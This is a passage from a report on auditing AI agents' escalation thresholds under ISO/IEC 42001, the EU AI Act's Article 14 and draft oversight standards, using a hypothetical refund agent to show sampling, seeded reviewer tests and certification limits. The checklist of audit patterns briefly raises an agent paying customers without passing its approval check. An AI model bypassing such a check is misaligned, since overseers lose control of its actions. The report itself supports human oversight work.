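B.6.2.6 gives the F1 score as an example of a performance measure. Applied to an escalation rule, the score would combine the share of escalated cases in which the agent was wrong with the share of the agent's errors that the rule escalated. A higher score is better.

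| Threshold | Errors escalated | Needless escalations | Missed errors | F1 score | Daily cost with a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 30 | 70 | 19 | 0.40 | $2,300 |
| 0.96 | 42 | 258 | 7 | 0.24 | $1,900 |

Choosing the threshold with the higher F1 score would cost the refund company an extra $400 a day. F1 gives a needless escalation the same weight as a missed error, but a missed error costs this company 25 times as much. The guidance makes the use of F1 conditional on assessing the impact of both kinds of mistake. A proper assessment would lead this company to choose a different measure, so copying the example without one would leave it worse off.

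Under B.6.2.6, performance assessments should reflect actual conditions of use as closely as possible, and can require the controlled introduction of wrong data. The refund company could cite this recommendation when it tests its reviewers by slipping requests with known answers into their queue.

Control A.6.2.8 requires an organisation to decide when its AI system keeps event logs, and the system must keep them at least while it is in use. The guidance suggests logging the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside its intended range, but the control does not specify what the logs must contain. A log with only those entries would not contain the confidence score, the threshold in force, the reviewer's answer, or whether a request went through because nobody replied in time.

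The company would have to decide on its own to record those details. It also chooses how long to keep the logs, subject to legal requirements and its own data policies. If customers usually dispute refunds within 90 days, deleting the logs after 30 days would remove the scores before the company learned which decisions were wrong.

### Should the standard set a threshold?

A single threshold would not work for every model. Liu and Du's two models needed very different thresholds to meet the same error target, so a standard that required 0.95 for all models would have been needlessly strict for one and too lenient for the other, while appearing equally strict for both.

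Confidence is also the wrong trigger for some tasks. The hospitals in the Swedish mammography trial routed scans by cancer risk, which a standard requiring a confidence threshold would have discouraged. Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 lists health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy among the sectors that can use the standard, and any threshold strict enough for a weapon would be far too strict for a program that predicts electricity demand. The standard's introduction explains that organisations can fit the level of control to each use.

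This flexibility means that a poor threshold can conform. The company that accepts a 5% error rate and reviews nothing, or one that monitors only whether its software applied the rule, can get the same certificate as the company that escalates 300 requests a day. An auditor may question the risk assessments of the first two, but the standard sets no figure they must meet.

The objections to a fixed number do not apply to requirements about measurement. ISO/IEC could require any organisation that lets an AI system act alone to state when a person steps in, estimate how many unreviewed decisions are wrong, and test the people who review the rest. These requirements would suit both a hospital and a refund desk, because each could still choose its own values. They would burden a small firm whose agent only sorts email, but the standard could limit them to decisions that the organisation's own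 impact assessment found would cause harm if wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 already contains most of what is needed. It recommends acceptable values for performance measures and training for overseers, but it does not require the error estimate or the test.

### More specific standards

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers detail that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. It deals with the transfer of control between a system and a person, including the cost of a transfer and how to handle uncertainty during it. This matters most for long tasks. For example, an employee who takes over a half-finished refund needs to know whether the agent has already sent the customer a voucher, and the agent must not send another one in the meantime.

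A working group of SC 42, the subcommittee behind ISO/IEC 42001, is responsible for ISO/IEC 42105, which is to give guidance on human oversight of AI systems in general. The project had reached the draft international standard stage by late 2025, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, which took public comments until 16 February 2026. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the British draft, is dated 24 November 2025. An organisation should not cite either draft as a published standard. Because the document offers guidance, a company could use it to design its reviews but would not normally seek certification against it.

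The most detailed work on oversight is under way in Europe, where CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, is preparing the EN 18229 series to support the EU's AI Act. Part 1 was originally going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together (Institute for Standardization of Serbia, 2025). It now covers only logging, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and human oversight has moved to part 3. Articles written before the split, such as *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) from VDE, a German electrical engineering association, still point to the wrong part.

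The draft of part 3 is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists its clauses, several of which concern problems familiar from escalation thresholds:

| Topic in prEN 18229-3 | Corresponding question for the refund company |
|---|---|
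| Reaction timeframe | How soon must someone answer an escalated request? |
| Overload and conflict | What happens when 500 requests arrive and staff can review 150? |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Which score or event calls in a person? |
| Retrospective review | Who checks the refunds that the agent paid alone? |
| Testing for automation bias | Do reviewers approve the agent's mistakes? |
| Disregard, override and reverse | Can staff undo a refund as well as refuse it? |

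The draft has a separate clause for cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. Another clause limits how much residual risk a supplier can leave for its customers to manage. ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause on any of the topics in the table, though an organisation could cover them all in its own procedures. The draft's clause on testing for automation bias is particularly welcome because it addresses what reviewers do, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers only their training.

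Part 3 may still change. DIN published the German draft on 7 August 2026 and set a comment deadline of 7 October 2026.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, so it applies whether or not an organisation has adopted any standard. Its first paragraph, as quoted in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This is a requirement on the system itself, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems.

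The fourth paragraph lists the abilities that Langer and colleagues used as their example. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to override an output and to reverse it in any particular situation. The stop button or similar procedure must halt the system in a safe state.

Article 14 sets no confidence threshold either. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, so an agent that handles confident cases alone could comply in principle. But the overseer needs to be able to reverse those decisions too. Suppose an agent screens job applications and rejects a candidate with 0.98 confidence. If nobody looks at such rejections and the candidate is never told how to object, the overseer has no practical way to reverse them. The company would need some way to find wrong rejections, such as checking a random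 sample.

The Act does contain one strict rule about review. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Some uses in policing, migration and border control are exempt. In this report's terms, this is an action gate with two reviewers, and it applies whatever the system's confidence score. The draft of EN 18229-3 has matching clauses on blocking unreviewed identifications and keeping the reviewers independent of each other.

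Under the third paragraph, as VDE explains, the provider (the company that places the system on the market) can build oversight measures into it, or the deployer (the organisation that uses it) can implement them. For example, a provider could ship the screening agent with a fixed escalation threshold, or supply calibrated scores and instruct each employer to set its own. The second arrangement lets employers take account of their own costs, but only if they have the data to do so.

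The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and deciding whether to refund a coffee machine does not obviously fall under any of them. An agent that screened job applicants would fall under employment.

Neither agent has to meet Article 14 yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in its Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

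### What the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 changes

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, on 13 March 2026. The international text was adopted without modification, according to the endorsement notice in SIST's edition, so the European standard contains no more about human oversight than the 2023 version. The new label may still give the impression that a certified company complies with the AI Act. The approval mainly affects national standards bodies, which had until September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards.

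A European standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the European Commission requested the standard to support the law and it has since been cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then start by assuming that a company that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The foreword to the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions no request from the Commission, and the edition has no annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act.

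The difference is clear from prEN 18286, a standard on quality management for providers of AI systems that CEN is writing for this purpose. The draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a Commission request in its foreword, and its Annex ZA sets out how the standard relates to the Act's requirements. Even this standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and the catalogue entry from that time lists the standard as neither published nor harmonised.

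The two standards also treat risk differently. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. In prEN 18286, quality means compliance with the Act's requirements for providers, and the draft explicitly requires providers to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The maker of the screening agent could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 with a criterion that accepted 5% of wrong rejections, but it could not rely on that criterion to show that people can effectively oversee the agent, as Article 14 will require.

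A company that already conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse its impact assessments, logs and training records for prEN 18286, because Annex D of prEN 18286 maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. For the escalation threshold, the company would need to add evidence about the system and its overseers, such as a test of whether the overseers notice wrong rejections and a demonstration that they can reverse them.

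## How an auditor can test an escalation threshold

An auditor can easily check whether a company has a written escalation threshold and whether its agent follows it, but to find out whether the threshold prevents harm, the auditor has to review decisions the agent made alone.

### Internal audits

Clause 9.2 of the standard, in the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, requires an organisation to audit its own AI management system at planned intervals. The audit must check whether the system meets the standard's requirements and the organisation's own, and whether the organisation has put it into practice effectively. The organisation can use its own employees or hire an outside firm to do the audit.

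The organisation must select auditors who will keep the audit objective and impartial, so the manager who set the refund company's threshold at 0.96 should not audit it. Top management must then consider the results in its regular review of the system, along with trends in faults and measurements.

Internal auditors are in the best position to test a threshold. They can spend weeks on the refund data and recommend a different value, which a certification auditor is not allowed to do.

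### The certification audit

Certification bodies follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, sets out the requirements of both.

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, including the AI policy and risk assessment, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and examine records to check whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. At the refund company, they might watch an employee handle an escalated request and then look up some past refunds in the log.

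Auditors work from samples, and they must tell the client that this makes their findings uncertain. The rules require "appropriate sampling" but don't specify a sample size. Suppose a software fault lets one in 50 low-scoring refunds through without review. An auditor who checks 25 low-scoring refunds has a 60% chance of missing the fault.

Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, it can accept a plan for correcting it. The people who decide whether to grant certification must not have taken part in the audit.

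Certification normally runs in three-year cycles, with a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year until the recertification audit in the third year. A surveillance audit always covers internal audits, complaints, changes and progress towards the client's objectives. It need not cover the whole system, so the auditors could go a year or more without opening the refund log.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. NABCB's checklist lists bias and data science among the subjects auditors must know, but doesn't mention calibration or tests of human reviewers. A team can bring in a technical expert for those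 last two subjects.

Auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement, so an auditor who thinks a threshold of 0.80 is reckless has to show that it conflicts with one, such as the company's own risk criteria. Certification bodies also may not carry out a client's internal audits or recommend specific solutions, so their auditors can report that the company has no evidence for 0.80 but cannot suggest 0.96.

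Auditors must determine whether the management system is effective and whether the client has achieved its objectives. If a company has set a maximum error rate for unreviewed refunds, auditors can check whether it has stayed within that limit.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to a stated scope. A retailer might have one that covers its product recommendations but not its refund agent. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A buyer can ask the certification body to confirm the certificate's scope and current validity.

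Even if the refund agent is within scope, the certificate does not show that its threshold is safe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that certification attests to a documented and audited process for handling AI risks, not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system.

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes a similar point about AI that controls physical equipment. It proposes that auditors add a separate finding about the system itself to each conformity finding, without changing the original. An auditor of the refund company could then write that the threshold is documented and approved, and add a second finding that nobody knows the error rate of unreviewed refunds. A buyer who saw only the certificate would not learn about the second finding.

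Certifying the agent itself would need a separate scheme for products or services under ISO/IEC 17065. According to ISO/IEC, such a scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests.

### Three questions about a threshold

An auditor can ask whether the company has documented and justified its threshold, whether it applies the threshold, and whether the threshold reduces harm. The table separates what ISO/IEC 42001 requires from what is only good practice.

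| Question | Evidence the standard requires | Good practice beyond the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Is it documented and justified? | Risk criteria, risk assessment, statement of applicability, managers' acceptance of the remaining risk | Cost calculation, calibration results on the company's own cases, dated history of threshold values |
| Is it applied? | Enough records to give confidence that processes ran as planned, evidence of reviewers' competence | A log that links each score and threshold to the reviewer's decision |
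| Does it reduce harm? | Monitoring of whether controls work, using measures the company chooses | Random checks of unreviewed decisions, tests of reviewers, comparison with the agent alone |

ISO/IEC 42001 notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended effect. A company could therefore answer the first two questions well and still have a threshold that prevents almost no errors.

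### Checking the justification

The auditor should ask for the cost of a review, the cost of an error, the reviewers' accuracy, and the source of each figure. The auditor can then recalculate the threshold in a few minutes, but will learn more by checking where the $100 for an error came from and whether anyone has updated it since the company began selling more expensive goods.

Calibration results should come from the company's own cases, because a supplier's benchmark may contain very different ones. Scores close to the threshold matter most. Suppose the company has checked 200 decisions scored at about 0.96 and found 192 right. The true success rate could be from about 92% to 98%. That range is narrow enough to rule out severe overconfidence, but too wide to tell whether a threshold of 0.95 would have been better.

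The threshold's change history should show each value, when it applied, who approved it and why. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to control changes to the documents its management system needs, for example through version control. But engineers may store the threshold as a software setting that nobody treats as a document, so the auditor should compare the setting with the written procedure.

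A dated history of threshold changes also makes it harder for the company to invent a justification afterwards, a risk that Langer and colleagues raise about audits of human oversight. If the company lowered its threshold each time the review queue grew, the auditor can see that staffing determined the value, regardless of the reason given in the risk assessment.

### Checking the application

The auditor should start with the company's payments and refusals instead of its list of escalated requests, because that list contains only the cases in which the rule worked. For each decision that took effect, the auditor needs the score, the threshold in force at the time, and the reviewer's answer if there was one. A program can match these records for all 365,000 requests in a year, so the auditor doesn't need to take a sample.

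Several patterns deserve a closer look:

- a score below the threshold with no reviewer's decision
- an approval recorded after the money had left
- a request that the system approved because nobody answered in time
- a payment in the bank records that is missing from the agent's log

The last of these could mean that the agent has a way to pay customers without passing through the check at all.

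The auditor can also test the check directly on a copy of the system that cannot make payments. The check should stop a request scored 0.95, a request with no score, and a request that arrives while the approval application is down. Developers often forget the last two cases, and a year of ordinary records may contain no examples of them.

The auditor can also compare the names in the log with the training records and may find that an untrained employee handles the escalated requests at night.

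### Finding the errors nobody reviewed

If people see only escalated requests, the company cannot count missed errors. It therefore has to select some automatic decisions at random and have people check them.

Suppose the company checks 300 random automatic decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. At 700 automatic decisions a day, a rate just under 1% could still mean about 2,500 errors a year, costing $250,000.

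Dividing 3 by the number of decisions checked gives a quick approximation. Stricter claims soon become expensive to test, as the table shows for reviews at $4 each.

| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Checks needed, with no errors found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $1,196 |
| 0.5% | 598 | $2,392 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $11,980 |

A single error in 300 checks raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The refund agent's real error rate on these requests is 1%, so a typical sample of 300 would contain about three errors, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. An auditor should be suspicious of a company that reports "an error rate of 1%" without giving the sample size.

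These figures assume that the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only half, finding none in 300 decisions is evidence only that the error rate is below about 2%. The company can reduce this problem by mixing the sampled decisions into the ordinary review queue and hiding the agent's answer, so that reviewers don't know which requests the agent was confident about.

The sample must also be random. A program should select decisions as the agent makes them, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and should include refusals as well as payments. A company may check more of the decisions just above the threshold, where errors are more likely, but it must then weight the results by how common such decisions are.

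Checking ten automatic decisions a day costs $40 and gives the company 300 checked decisions in a month. The checks can also show when the agent gets worse. Suppose the company investigates whenever it finds at least three errors in a week's 70 checks. If the error rate stays at 1%, this happens in about 3% of weeks. If fraudsters push the rate up to 5%, the company has a 69% chance of noticing in the first full week.

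A certification auditor on a short visit can't check hundreds of refunds. The auditor can ask how the company selected its sample, recheck a few of the decisions, and see what the company did about the errors it found.

### Testing the reviewers

Testers can measure whether reviewers catch the agent's errors in ordinary working conditions by slipping seeded cases, which are requests with known answers, into the review queue. Some should contain a wrong proposal from the agent and others a correct one, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every wrong one.

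Seeded errors that are too obvious will make reviewers look better than they are, so the company should base them on real errors from its random checks. It should also spread them out, because adding 50 wrong proposals to a single day's queue would put reviewers on alert, while two or three a day would barely change the share of errors they see. The payment system must recognise the seeded cases so that it does not pay them.

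If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. That range is narrow enough to set a threshold. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, the best threshold is 0.940 at the bottom of the range and 0.955 at the top. The test is too imprecise to judge individuals, because an employee who caught seven errors out of ten may be no worse than a colleague who caught nine.

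Seeded cases also help an auditor interpret a low override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers change or reject. Suppose the refund company's reviewers correctly override 15 of 300 escalated requests, a rate of 5%. If they catch 90% of seeded errors, the 300 requests probably contained about 17 errors. In that case the agent has improved, and the company may be escalating too much. If they catch only 36% of seeded errors, the requests probably contained about 42 errors, and the reviewers missed about 27 of them.

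### After a new model or prompt

A new model or prompt can change an agent's scores, so the auditor should check whether the company has changed the model, the prompt or the agent's tools since the latest calibration. If the company calibrated in January and switched models in March, it has no evidence that its threshold works with the new model. It also can't use random checks from before the switch to estimate the new agent's error rate.

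Annual audits are too infrequent to catch a threshold that a model update has left miscalibrated. A certified company must tell its certification body without delay about major changes to its management system, but it could easily regard a model update as routine. The company should recalibrate the threshold as part of releasing any new version of the model.

A company can test the escalation threshold for a new version of an agent by running that version on stored past cases with known answers. These should include automatic decisions that were checked at random. A set made up only of escalated requests would reveal little about how the new version handles the easy cases that make up most of its work. The company should then check more automatic decisions than usual for the first few weeks, since current requests may differ from the stored ones.

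### The ICO's audit toolkit

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has an audit toolkit that includes *Human review*. *Human review* lists ways to meet the ICO's expectations and further options to consider, and it is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 in several places.

| Subject | ICO's toolkit |
|---|---|
| Testing | Document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance |
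| Overrides | Log each one with the reviewer's reasons |
| Workload | Give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time |
| Independence | Make sure reviewers can influence senior decisions |
| Faulty reviews | Have a process for repeating or overturning them |
| Seeded cases (optional) | Conduct "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information |

The items on workload and independence are the most valuable additions. An auditor using this list would ask how many requests each employee handles per hour, and whether a reviewer who thinks the agent is getting worse can reach someone with the power to switch it off.

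The ICO also warns that reviewers can introduce their own errors into a system. At the refund company, this could happen if engineers recalibrated the scores using reviewers' mistaken overrides.

The toolkit also lacks a sample size, an acceptable error rate, and a requirement that the sample include decisions nobody reviewed. It concerns data protection, particularly people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, and a refund for a coffee machine may not count as such a decision. A company outside the UK, or one with lower stakes, can still use the same list for an internal audit.

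### Does certification change outcomes?

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, describes the evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. These results provide little evidence about escalation, because a company can gain its customers' trust without making fewer errors.

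Research on workplace safety is more informative. OHSAS 18001, the basis for today's ISO 45001, was a management system standard for health and safety. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required processes rather than specific outcomes, such as a maximum number of accidents. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official US workplace injury data. It compared how injuries changed over time at certified workplaces and similar uncertified ones, and estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%.

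They also found that workplaces that already had fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. A certificate can therefore help a buyer identify safer companies, even if certification didn't make them safer. A regulator who wants certification to improve safety should care only about the 20%.

The results vary from place to place. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, OHSAS 18001 certification was only loosely related to accident rates, and it was more common in sectors with worse accident records.

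BSI, which publishes standards and sells certification, cites a study of 26,000 companies certified to ISO 45001, where accident frequency fell by 22.6% on average. Attributing that drop to certification would require knowing how accident frequency changed at comparable uncertified companies.

These findings may not carry over to AI agents. Injuries are hard to overlook, and employers usually have to record them, so a company can tell whether its safety measures work. When nobody catches a refund agent's error, it goes unrecorded unless someone later checks a sample. Certification could therefore improve a company's paperwork for years without anyone noticing that its error rate had stayed the same.

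Defenders of AI certification argue that auditors with specialist knowledge and clear rules can make it credible. ISO (2025) makes this case for ISO/IEC 42006, which it expects to make audits more consistent and their results more trusted. An audit is also useful in practice because someone has to write the threshold down, a manager has to accept the remaining risk, and an outside auditor returns every year to ask whether anything has changed.

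Critics object that all this can happen without anyone measuring the agent's errors. Langer and colleagues see much the same weakness in checklists. *CORTEX* points out that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't classify the ways AI systems fail or give a method for scoring a system's exposure to risk.

Both sides have a point, and the refund company can satisfy both cheaply. Ten random checks a day would cost it only about $14,600 a year. An auditor could use those results and a set of seeded cases to assess what the threshold achieves as well as whether the company follows it. A buyer who relies on a supplier's agent should ask for the results of both tests along with the certificate.
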